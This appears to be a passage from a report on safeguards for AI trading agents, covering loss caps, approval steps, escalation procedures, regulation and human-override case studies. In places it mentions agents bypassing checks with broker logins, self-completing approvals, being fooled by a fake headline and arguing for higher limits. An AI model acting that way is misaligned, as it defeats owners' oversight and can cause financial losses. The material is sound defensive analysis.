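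- worst loss with both puts = (100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400
- worst loss with only the sold put = (100 − 0 − 1) × 100 = $9,900

| Stock price at expiry | Both puts | Sold put only |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $90 | $400 loss | $900 loss |
| $50 | $400 loss | $4,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

An agent that skipped the second put would not pay for it, so its real loss would be slightly smaller. Apart from that saving, the two positions give the same result unless the stock falls below $95, so a record of past profits may not show that the protection is missing.

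With a $1,000 cap on possible loss, the check allows the spread but blocks the put sold without protection. A limit of ten contracts per order would allow both, even though ten unprotected puts could lose $99,000.

The check has to evaluate the whole position as it would stand after the order. If the account already holds the spread, an order to sell the $95 put raises the worst loss from $400 to $9,900, even though it only disposes of something the account owns. A similar exposure arises if the broker fills the two halves of a spread separately and the sold put goes through first, which is another reason to send both as one order. The check should pass any order that lowers the worst loss, even when the account is over its cap, or it will stop the agent from buying protection.

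An owner can run this check in their own code, with their own cap. But an agent that knows the broker login and can run programs may be able to bypass the check, so the owner should give the login only to the checking program. A check at the broker applies to every order, however it arrives, and protects customers who wouldn't know how to build one.

### What the published designs enforce

In their September 2026 audit, Wang and Saxena looked for such limits in 15 academic designs for trading agents. Seven have an official code release, and none of these enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a drawdown limit outside the model.

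Stop-loss values appear in only two of the releases. In TradingAgents, the model fills in the stop-loss as a field in its report. FinAgent includes a stop-loss strategy, but the program never calls it. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code has neither.

None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so on their own they can't lose anyone's money. The danger comes when a developer connects one to a live account, which lets it trade but doesn't limit it. TradingAgents has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars show interest, but nobody has counted how many of the people who starred it trade with it.

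Fifteen designs are also a small sample of the field, since Xia and colleagues counted 80 tested systems. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much of the code rating in three runs, which agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. Wang and Saxena settled the disagreements by checking the source code. When they tried a language model on the papers, it disagreed with the human experts on 53% of judgments, so the finer grades deserve some caution. The finding about missing limits is more reliable, because an automated search of the code also covered risk limits and order submission.

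### What 26 options agents allow

Wang and Saxena's October survey covers products that can trade. They screened 765 GitHub repositories and found 215 options agents, along with eight interfaces that brokers provide for agents. They then used documentation and code to score 26 systems, including all eight broker interfaces, both of the academic systems they found, every open-source project with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen to show a range of designs.

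| Group | Scored | Can place orders | No mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Outside pre-trade limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, hand-picked | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Ten of the 22 systems enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model, but six of the ten are hand-picked projects. Among the systems that were not hand-picked, only four of the 15 that can place orders enforce such a limit. The definition is also generous, because it accepts mandatory human approval in place of a cap. Only four of the 22 compute the maximum loss and enforce a cap on it before the order goes out, as the spread example requires.

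The broker's rules often determine the largest possible loss. Alpaca's official server sends option orders with no confirmation step, but Alpaca rejects uncovered options (those sold with nothing to cap the loss) for every customer. An agent there can't incur an unlimited loss, however poor its code. It can still lose a lot, since selling one put with a $100 strike can oblige the account to pay $10,000 for stock that has fallen below that value. Webull's server code contains limits on order value and quantity, but neither of the routines that check option orders applies them. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit was likewise not applied to orders.

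One of the best-guarded systems came from a hackathon. Fixed rules screen each trade first, and the model can only accept or reject the trades that pass. The system has eight safeguards outside the model, compared with at most three for any broker interface. Its code repository has no stars, and it trades with simulated money.

Wang and Saxena scored documented designs at one point in time and did not test live behaviour. Their scores therefore leave out safeguards that a company runs but doesn't document, and include any that a user has switched off. They rated each system at its most permissive settings and the highest options approval a customer could have, so an unbounded loss is possible on the 13 systems, but many of their users may have accounts that don't allow it.

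One person scored the first half of the systems. A language model helped score the other 13, and no second person scored the set independently. The survey also leaves out private trading firms and 201 of the eligible repositories. Of the 215 repositories, 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single hackathon, and many of those may never trade real money. The counts are good evidence that brokers and developers often leave these controls out, but they don't measure how often agents lose money as a result.

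### Approval steps that nobody has to take

Of the 17 systems that can trade without a mandatory human step, ten have no approval step. The other seven have one that the agent can complete itself, that is off by default, or that a documented setting can disable.

The server from tastytrade, a US options broker, has a confirmation step that the agent can complete by itself. The agent submits a trial order, receives a token, and sends the token back within 60 seconds to place the real order. This catches an agent whose real order differs from its trial, but an agent that has settled on a bad trade will submit it twice. The step doesn't count as human approval because the order can go ahead without a person acting.

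Optional approval is harder to classify. Robinhood's agent skips the review when the customer asks it to, and an open-source connector for Schwab accounts drops its approval step if the user starts it with a certain setting. A customer decides on every order if approval is on and the agent can't turn it off. The product as a whole still doesn't qualify as human-controlled, because nothing guarantees that any particular account has approval on. Anyone judging an agent has to check the account's settings and who can change them.

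Wang and Saxena recommend sending the confirmation through a channel that the agent doesn't control, such as the broker's own phone app. The confirmation should apply to one exact order and show the broker's calculation of the maximum loss. If the agent then changes the strike price or drops half of a spread, the approval no longer matches and the order fails.

Only three systems, including Interactive Brokers' older AI Integration, require a person to approve every order in every documented configuration. Two others can place orders, but the model in each can only veto trades.

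Approval doesn't cap the loss either. Interactive Brokers' older product and TradeStation's connector both let the customer approve an uncovered position if the account allows one. Unless people review proposals very well, an account that can sell options needs the maximum-loss check as well as approval.

### Whether models keep to their own stops

The Alpha Arena trade is encouraging. BestHub reports that Claude kept to its exit plan through 443 market updates while it held the bitcoin. But the price reached the profit target, so the trade didn't test whether Claude would accept a loss at its stop. Nof1, the lab that ran the contest, wanted to learn whether models reliably follow simple risk rules and where they contradict their earlier plans. Nof1 says in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that it has only "partial answers" from the first season.

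Larger records look better, but mainly because code carried out the exits. Barton and colleagues found no abandoned plans in 131 exits from positions with a fixed stop and target. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, a company's study of its own agents, the model set the stop and a separate engine executed it. The high share of losses that stayed within the stops is therefore evidence about the engine, not about what a model would do if it had to sell at a loss by itself.

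The contests do show how much an agent can lose without any malfunction. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances after Alpha Arena's first season, which lasted just over two weeks:

| Model | Final balance | Change from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
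| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts OpenAI's loss slightly higher, at 63%. Together, the four losing accounts were down about $20,400. Each balance must have fallen past $8,000, a 20% loss, so an outside rule that closed the positions and halted the agent at that point would have limited the losses to about $2,000 each, or $8,000 combined, plus slippage. The rule might also have stopped the two winners if their balances had dipped that far before recovering.

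Later contests add little evidence about stop-losses. Grok 4.20 won the next season in December 2025 with an average gain of 12%, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, but two profitable weeks can't show how a model behaves when it reaches its loss limit. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade from January to March on Kalshi, a market for bets on real-world events. Its rules barred people from overriding individual trades. A buyer on Kalshi can lose only what the bet cost, so the size of each bet limits losses more than any stop does.

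The largest documented losses with real money come from Barton and colleagues' earlier system, in which 3,505 customer-funded accounts traded newly created cryptocurrencies for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, and the median account ended with about half its starting value. The contest was harsh by design, with a 2.3% fee on each trade and periodic elimination of the weakest coin. Barton and colleagues' later fleet, mostly on paper accounts, lost $217,000 between 8 June and 26 July. Forced liquidations ended 3.2% of its positions but accounted for 74% of its gross losses. A leverage cap outside the model could have prevented many of these liquidations.

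In all these cases the agents were trading badly, and none of the sources describes a runaway fault like Knight's. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent, but this is weak reassurance because these products are only months old and customers have no duty to publish their losses. The case for a maximum-loss check therefore rests on the arithmetic of the positions and on older failures, since nobody has yet documented a disaster that such a check would have stopped.

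### When the outside limit is missing

A limit outside the model protects the account only while the limit is running. In one 48-hour period, Barton and colleagues' agents opened 35 positions, 24 of which had no stop. The agents had requested the stops, but the system had hit a quota on such orders and didn't try again. *The Control Layer* reports that a configuration setting switched off the engine's stops from 13 to 25 August 2026, while the company was moving its infrastructure. The agents were already placing real orders, and bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two of those days.

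In both failures, an ordinary engineering mistake left the agents able to keep trading without protection. The order path can prevent this by treating the position and its stop as a single request, so that the position opens only if the broker accepts both. The checking program should also reject new orders whenever it can't confirm that the limits are on.

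## Writing the escalation procedure

An outside limit can halt the agent at any hour, but a person still has to decide what to do with the 12,000 shares and when the agent may trade again. An owner who starts thinking about this when the alarm goes off will waste the minutes that the limits have bought. A written escalation procedure settles six questions beforehand:

1. Which events send an alert, and to whom?
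2. How soon must that person decide?
3. What may they do alone?
4. What happens if nobody answers?
5. Which command counts when a rule and a person disagree?
6. Who may restart the agent, and on what conditions?

If the order check blocks a single purchase over the position cap, the limit has worked, and the owner can read about it in a log that evening. Three such blocks in five minutes suggest a fault, so the owner needs a phone call. The owner also needs a call when the monitoring program fails, because otherwise the owner's phone would look the same as it does in a calm market. The monitor can send a signal every 30 seconds to the program that checks orders. If two signals in a row fail to arrive, that program blocks new orders and calls the owner.

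### Four levels for the example account

Suppose the account holds 12,000 shares bought with cash at $50 each. The owner has appointed a deputy, whose login can halt the agent but not restart it. The levels and times below are hypothetical.

| Level | Trigger | What the system does | Who decides, and by when | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A loss of $20,000 in the day, or six orders in five minutes | Calls the owner | Owner, within 4 minutes | Reduced limits |
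| Reduced limits | No decision after 4 minutes, or a loss of $25,000 | Blocks purchases, slows sales and calls the deputy | Owner or deputy, within 12 minutes of the warning | Halt |
| Halt | No decision after 12 minutes, a loss of $30,000, ten orders in five minutes, or a command from either person | Blocks new orders, cancels open ones except protective orders, and calls both people | Owner, within 30 minutes, on whether to keep the shares | The agent stays halted and the account keeps the shares |
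| Liquidation | The owner's command, or a loss of $45,000 during a halt | On command, sells in pieces with a minimum price; otherwise calls the owner again | Owner, within 15 minutes | Keep the shares; the deputy may sell from the next trading day |

When a fault causes fast losses, the halt comes almost immediately after the warning. An agent losing $24,000 a minute reaches the hard limit 25 seconds after the warning. At night, the warning itself triggers the halt.

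The 12 minutes come from the response times worked out earlier: one minute to see the alert, eight to understand it, two to decide and one for the stop to take effect. A deputy called after four minutes doesn't have time to start from the beginning, because spending another eight minutes on the logs would delay the stop until minute 16. The deputy's written instruction is therefore to halt the agent without looking for the cause. This takes about three minutes, so the orders stop by minute seven. For a fault that loses $833 a minute, stopping at minute seven instead of minute 12 saves about $4,200.

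Silencing the alarm must not stop the clock. Otherwise an owner who taps the screen half asleep lets the agent continue without having decided to. Only an explicit command to continue, given by the owner, should stop it. That command should expire after, say, 30 minutes, and it doesn't change the $30,000 limit.

Reduced limits are useful when a complete halt would be premature. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the Futures Industry Association, a trade body for the futures and options markets, describes a kill switch that can block orders that add risk while allowing orders that reduce it. This lets a working agent exit a position, but a faulty one could sell everything, so this account allows only two sales of up to 500 shares each every five minutes. Even if the agent tried to sell continuously, it could sell at most 3,000 shares before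 the 12 minutes ran out.

Keeping the shares when nobody answers suits a cash account, because the account can't end up owing money, but the loss can grow. After a loss of $45,000 the shares are worth $555,000, and with 2% daily volatility they will lose a further $41,000 or more over the next five trading days about one time in 20. The deputy therefore gains the authority to sell after a day. An account with borrowed money needs a preset partial sale as its default instead, because its broker may otherwise sell first.

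### Anyone may stop the agent, but few may restart it

Many procedures allow anyone on duty to stop the agent but only one or two people to restart it. With the earlier figures for the example agent, a halt is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 0.35%, so a vague suspicion is enough. Whoever restarts it should be more than 99.6% sure that the fault has gone, which usually requires reading logs and checking positions.

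A deputy who has the authority to halt the agent but expects an argument about lost profits will wait for more evidence, so the procedure should say that nobody has to justify a false alarm. The agent may also halt itself, but it must not be able to undo a halt.

FIA is more reluctant and treats the kill switch as a last resort, for use after a qualitative decision when other actions have failed or aren't feasible. It suggests that good pre-trade limits at every level might make the switch redundant. This caution makes sense for a firm with thousands of open orders, some of which hedge others, because cancelling them all at once can create new risks. It is less convincing for one agent with 12,000 shares. Reserving the switch for last makes more likely the kind of delay that happened at Knight Capital, where staff kept looking for the cause while orders continued to go out.

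FIA recommends that firms be able to stop individual trading systems where possible, and that the software warn users what the switch will do. A firm with 50 agents can therefore let anyone on duty halt one of them, but let only a few senior people halt all 50. The firm can rely on its automatic limits during the time it takes to reach those people.

### When a rule and a person disagree

For trading, the simplest policy is to follow the more restrictive command, whoever gave it. The agent halts when the loss reaches $30,000, even if the owner has already told it to continue. It also halts if the deputy orders it to, even when every measure looks normal. The same policy applies between the customer and the broker. According to FIA, a trader should not be able to override a kill switch that the broker has used.

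An owner could get round this policy by raising the limit. Raising it from $30,000 to $40,000 during an incident has the same effect as restarting the agent, but skips the checks. Increases should therefore wait until the next trading day, though reductions can apply at once.

Selling is harder because neither "sell" nor "hold" is always the more restrictive command. The system and the owner might also both sell. Suppose the system starts selling the 12,000 shares, and the owner, watching the price fall, sells 12,000 by phone. If the broker allows short sales, the account ends up short 12,000 shares, a position worth about $570,000 at $47.50 that loses money if the price recovers. Only one of them can control the position at a time. An owner who wants to take over should first pause the automatic sale, wait for the broker to confirm that any unfilled orders are cancelled, and then sell only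 the shares that the broker's record shows are still in the account.

### When nobody knows which state is safer

If an escalation that gets no reply is to default to the safer state, somebody has to know which state that is. A half-hedged position shows how this can fail. Suppose an agent in an account that permits short selling plans to buy $300,000 of stock A and short $300,000 of stock B, a close competitor. Each stock has 2% daily volatility, and their correlation is 0.9. The agent is halted after it has bought all of A but shorted only half of the planned amount of B.

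| Command | What the account holds | Typical daily movement |
|---|---|---|
| Halt and hold | $300,000 of A, short $150,000 of B | $3,550 |
| Finish the hedge | $300,000 of A, short $300,000 of B | $2,680 |
| Sell half of A | $150,000 of A, short $150,000 of B | $1,340 |
| Sell all of A | Short $150,000 of B | $3,000 |
| Buy back B | $300,000 of A | $6,000 |
| Close both | Nothing | $0 |

The movement is the standard deviation of the combined profit or loss. Selling all of A, the obvious emergency action, hardly reduces it and leaves a short position with unlimited potential loss. Checking each stock separately would be even worse. It would let the agent buy back B, because that makes a position smaller, but block the rest of the short sale, even though completing it would lower the risk. Whether an order is risk-reducing therefore has to be judged across the whole account.

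Closing both positions removes the risk only if both orders go through, and during an incident one may fail. Selling half of A needs one order and removes most of the risk, so it is a reasonable default. It would be the wrong choice if the correlation had broken down, for example because a third company had made a bid for B. The agent should have to register the two trades as a pair, with a fallback, before it sends the first order. If no fallback is registered, the system should hold and call the owner urgently.

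Exchanges offer a service that cancels a trader's open orders when the connection drops. FIA wants it to remain optional because cancelling can add risk as well as remove it. FIA also notes that brokers typically can't pass on such a cancellation when the connection between customer and broker fails. The customer then has to contact the broker to have the orders cancelled by hand, so the escalation procedure needs a paper copy of the broker's emergency number and the account details.

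### What the law requires of firms and brokers

The most detailed legal requirements are in RTS 6, a European regulation that the UK kept after leaving the EU. The FCA Handbook publishes the UK text as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). The regulation applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading and places no duties on private owners.

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities markets authority, says the article does not in practice require a single button that cancels everything. Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders, so a firm can comply with it and still hold shares it bought by mistake. Article 14 requires a policy on when to use the kill function, arrangements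 for managing outstanding orders and positions, and a way of shutting down without disrupting the market.

Article 15 lists the pre-trade limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages. It also limits how many times a strategy can repeat without a person stepping in. Once a strategy reaches that number, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm may send an order its limits have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release and a designated individual must authorise it. The example account can copy this by having the deputy check any release the owner wants to make.

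ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how supervisors should read these articles. ESMA wrote the non-binding briefing after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets prompted a review, which found that firms' practices often diverged and were not always robust. The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader may override after a warning, from hard blocks, which the trading desk cannot override. Traders must not get round a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order. The head of the desk does not count as an independent check on its traders.

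Under Article 16, both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the trading in real time, and alerts must go out within five seconds of the event. At $24,000 a minute, a five-second delay costs $2,000. The article sets no deadline for the human response beyond "as soon as possible", so a firm could send every alert on time and still take 17 minutes to act. It also requires firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. In 2025 the FCA found significant variation in how well trading firms complied with RTS 6, according to CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*.

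These rules still apply to a firm that has a person approve every order. In ESMA's view, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets any parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a trader authorises the order before it is sent. When one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible for complying. The briefing doesn't discuss retail customers' agents, but on this reading a European broker that accepts their orders would probably have to meet RTS 6 itself.

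In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, governs brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. A broker must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards. The only exception lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks, but not the credit and error checks, to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer. The SEC found that Knight Capital had broken this rule.

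Because the broker has exclusive control of its limit, neither a customer nor the customer's agent can loosen it. ESMA expects the same of European firms that give clients direct access to a trading venue. But the broker sets that limit to protect itself and the market. The limit could allow the example account to invest its whole $1 million, so the owner still has to set the 12,000-share cap and the $30,000 loss limit. The US rule also has no procedure like Article 15's for releasing a blocked order.

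For now, a European trading firm's duty to have a stop button comes from RTS 6, and the EU's AI Act adds very little. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. However, ESMA notes that algorithmic trading is not currently among the high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not apply to it, though the list is reviewed annually. If a trading system interacts directly with people, the Act's transparency duties may apply, but these concern telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

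### What the guidance adds

FIA's practices are the most concrete, because futures firms have used such controls for years and FIA applies them to AI unchanged. The newer guidance covers AI agents in finance generally and gives more detail on when an agent should have to ask a person.

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) opened a consultation on a non-binding "menu" of 12 sound practices for financial institutions adopting AI (FSB, 2026). According to The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), the FSB warned that agents might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly, and urged firms to set clear boundaries. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations on oversight.

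In its response, the consultancy MSP Advisory objected that the draft identified where traditional controls break down and then relaxed those controls. It argued that if one AI is to watch another, the two must be designed not to fail together. The objection is sound, but using a different model may not be enough. In the tests described earlier, DeepSeek and Gemini both sold every time they saw the fake SEC headline. A monitor that counts orders or measures losses would not have been fooled by the headline, because it would not have read it.

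JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July, supports the draft's general approach and describes the controls the bank is building for agents. Its most useful idea for an escalation procedure is "escalation boundaries". The firm decides in advance which actions an agent may never take, which need approval from one or two people, and which need some additional control. The decision depends on the action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, how sensitive it is, and whom it affects outside the firm. In the example account, reversing a mistaken purchase of 2,000 shares costs about $40 if the price hasn't moved, so a purchase of that size needs no approval. Selling an uncovered call option belongs on the prohibited list.

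The bank also wants to be able to halt an agent, restrict it or revoke its access. An agent that can't finish a task safely should pause or hand over to a person instead of retrying repeatedly. The bank separates accountability, meaning who owns the system and its decisions, from oversight, which may be automatic. It also recommends reviewing the pattern of approvals and overrides for signs of rubber-stamping.

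On 15 October the FSB published its final guidance, replacing the June draft. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. These triggers are similar to JPMorganChase's escalation boundaries. The FSB also dropped a line telling firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", a comparison the bank had advised against.

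Banks have resisted turning any of this into fixed rules. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach based on principles rather than prescriptive rules. JPMorganChase likewise prefers illustrative practices to fixed technical requirements, and words most of its recommendations as things firms "should consider". They have a point, because a four-minute deadline that suits one account would be absurd for another. But a deputy still needs to know whether to wait four minutes or 40. Neither FIA's advice on kill switches nor JPMorganChase's list contains a response time, so each firm has to work out its own from its loss rates and drills, and write it down.

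### Before the agent trades again

With the agent halted, the owner can take the conditions for a restart one at a time.

**Finding the cause.** If the stock fell and the agent behaved as designed, the owner only needs to confirm the prices with a second source. If the agent malfunctioned, someone has to find out why, fix it and check the repair. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after changes to an algorithm's decision rules, data feeds or kill switch. A new prompt deserves the same caution, because new prompts or access to new tools can change an agent's actions and capabilities, according to the FSB's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The owner should also clear the agent's stored notes, since Barton and colleagues found an agent still citing deleted instructions three weeks later. If nobody can find the cause, the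 agent can go back to simulated trading.

Before restarting the agent, the owner should load the broker's position figures into it, confirm that no old orders remain open, and delete any proposals it prepared before the halt. A sale may have gone through just before the halt cancelled the rest, leaving the agent's record at 12,000 shares when the account has 10,000. If the agent relied on that record and later sold everything, the account could end up 2,000 shares short. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own trading logs with the records of brokers and trading venues, in real time where those records are available in real time.

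Before the agent restarts, the owner has to decide what to do about the daily loss counter, which stands at its $30,000 limit. If the counter is left there, the agent will halt again at once. Resetting it to zero would allow a second $30,000 loss on the same day, twice what the owner was willing to accept. The simplest option is to wait until the next trading day. If that isn't practical, the owner can authorise a small additional loss, such as $3,000, and record the reason. Before the agent places its first order, someone should also send a test order that exceeds the order cap, to confirm that the order check blocks it.

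The agent should restart with a small position cap. With a cap of 1,200 shares and orders of 200, an agent that fell back into the loop would lose $24 a minute instead of $240, and the order-rate limit would stop it after it lost about $20. The owner can raise the cap to 6,000 shares after a clean day and to 12,000 after a clean week. A clean day is only modest evidence that the fault is fixed. An agent that decides every four minutes makes about 97 decisions in a trading day, and even if none of them goes wrong, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3% per decision at the 95% confidence level. If the original fault depended on a rare event, such as a fake headline, even a clean week shows little unless someone has replayed that event.

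The owner gives the command to restart the agent after the deputy has checked the broker's figures and the limits. If the owner is away, the agent stays stopped.

A broker that has halted many customers' agents at once also has to restart them gradually. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, 400 agents restarted together could sell 500 shares a second, and the price would have to fall by more than $6 before the value traders bought shares that fast. If the broker spread the restarts evenly over an hour and every agent still sold, the agents would sell about 33 shares a second, and the value traders would buy them after a fall of about 42 cents.

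## Whether human overrides help

The escalation procedure relies on people to stop faulty agents that the automatic rules miss, and to decide when halted agents may trade again. Within 15 minutes one morning in 2022, a Citigroup trader made one override to continue and another to stop.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A client of Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader tried to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. It was a UK bank holiday, and a tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable. At 8:54 the trader entered the basket directly into the desk's order system, but typed 58 million in the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, more than 7,600 times what the trader intended.

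The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order almost minute by minute. The trader checked the basket's value in a field that multiplied the number of units by a price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only 18 were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 came from hard limits, which a trader can't override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The other 646 came from soft limits. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them without scrolling down. Reading the whole list at one warning a second would have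 taken almost 12 minutes.

One soft limit, set at $100 million, applied to the basket's total value. It triggered a warning, but the missing price feed affected this warning too, so it showed only that the system could not find the value. A final confirmation box then showed the total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the orders | Stocks | Value |
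|---|---|---|
| Hard limits blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended them after they had started | 242 | $163 billion |
| They kept running until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard limits capped the order for each stock at $2 billion or 200 million shares, but nothing capped the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on baskets since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order.

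The execution algorithm started selling at 8:56:40, in small pieces scheduled over the day. Within six seconds the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally monitored these alerts had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because of staff leave, and the covering desk did not escalate them. As European shares fell, the covering desk's staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31 and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

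The Citigroup trader ended the incident by cancelling the order. At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system, expecting to see a long position of about $1.08 billion, and found a short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. By then the order had run for 13 minutes and 50 seconds, sold $1.4 billion of shares and cost Citigroup $48 million. Two regulators later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

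The automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, and a person stopped the rest. But a person had also let $196 billion through a few minutes earlier, and the people responsible for watching for such orders did not connect the falling market with their own firm. The trader succeeded at 9:07 because of two advantages the watchers lacked: a rough idea of what the position should be, and a view of a system that didn't depend on the broken calculation. Someone who supervises a trading agent can have both if the monitoring screen shows the position the agent is supposed to hold beside the one in the broker's records.

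A person placed this order, so we can't infer from the case how often supervisors of agents would make the same mistake. But it is strong evidence that a pop-up warning hardly works as a limit when a busy person can dismiss it, along with 645 others, in one click.

### Raising the limit

People can also override a rule by changing it. Citigroup's execution system suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised that threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the incident on 2 May 2022, when the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more. Raising the threshold in 2020 was reasonable, but the increase should have had an expiry date.

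In an earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, a client wanted to move a large holding to Citigroup, which required the firm to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. According to the PRA, the monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit. The desk did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

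The staff were trying to get a legitimate trade through, and splitting the order was an obvious way to do it. But their software did not show that the purchase had a matching sale, and it listed alerts in sequence instead of by size. Anyone who releases a blocked order needs to see the orders that belong with it, for the same reason that an agent should register the two halves of a hedge as a pair.

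The most costly example, from JPMorgan Chase in 2012, involved human traders rather than an agent. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office had built a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of the year (*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, 2013). Senior people received the alerts. When the portfolio pushed a main risk measure over its limit in January, executives temporarily raised the limit. The office then adopted a new model that cut its measured risk by about half, which ended the breach without reducing the position. The portfolio roughly tripled over the first quarter.

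On 23 March the head of the office ordered the traders to stop trading. This override came when the year's losses were still well under $1 billion, but the bank still held the position and eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. Escalation had made the right people aware of the limit breaches, but nothing happened automatically when they failed to act. The traders understood the portfolio best, so their explanations for each breach would have been hard to reject. An agent's owner faces a similar difficulty when the agent itself supplies the argument for a higher limit.

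### Students who could halt their robots

These incidents become public because something went badly wrong. Nobody publishes a notice when a trader correctly ignores a false alarm, so case histories probably make overriding an alarm to keep trading look worse than it is. Experiments avoid this bias, but so far they have tested much simpler situations.

In *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) gave participants control of their own trading robots and varied whether participants could halt them. The 137 participants, students at two Australian universities, traded in 17 separate markets, nearly all with eight people. They traded one stock over 15 periods of a few minutes each. At the end of each period the stock paid a random dividend worth 50 cents on average, and after the last one it was worthless. Its true value was therefore $7.50 at the start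 and fell by 50 cents a period. Everyone knew this, but in markets of this kind people reliably bid the price far above the true value before it crashes.

The robots followed simple instructions: some kept an offer to buy or sell open at a price the participant had chosen, while others waited for someone else to make a good enough offer. Participants could also trade by hand throughout. In four markets, they had no robots. In seven, they could halt or replace a robot at any time. In three, they could not stop a robot until the period ended. In the last three, they also had to pay a penalty if they didn't launch one in time.

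| Rules for robots | Markets | Launches per period | Average gap between price and true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 4 | – | $1.79 |
| Halt at any time | 7 | 11.2 | $1.72 |
| No halting during a period | 3 | 4.7 | $2.09 |
| No halting, and a penalty for not using one | 3 | 8.0 | $1.61 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. The researchers found no good evidence for their expectation that people would choose robots more carefully when they couldn't stop them, and so keep prices closer to the true value. Markets with robots of any kind had a wider gap between buying and selling prices for about the first ten periods, and the freedom to halt the robots made no clear difference to that gap.

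Sudden crashes and surges were significantly more common in markets where participants had to use a robot than in markets without robots, but not in markets where robots were merely available. This is mildly reassuring about the power to halt, but the comparison changes two things at once, because participants in the markets with the penalty had to use robots and also could not stop them.

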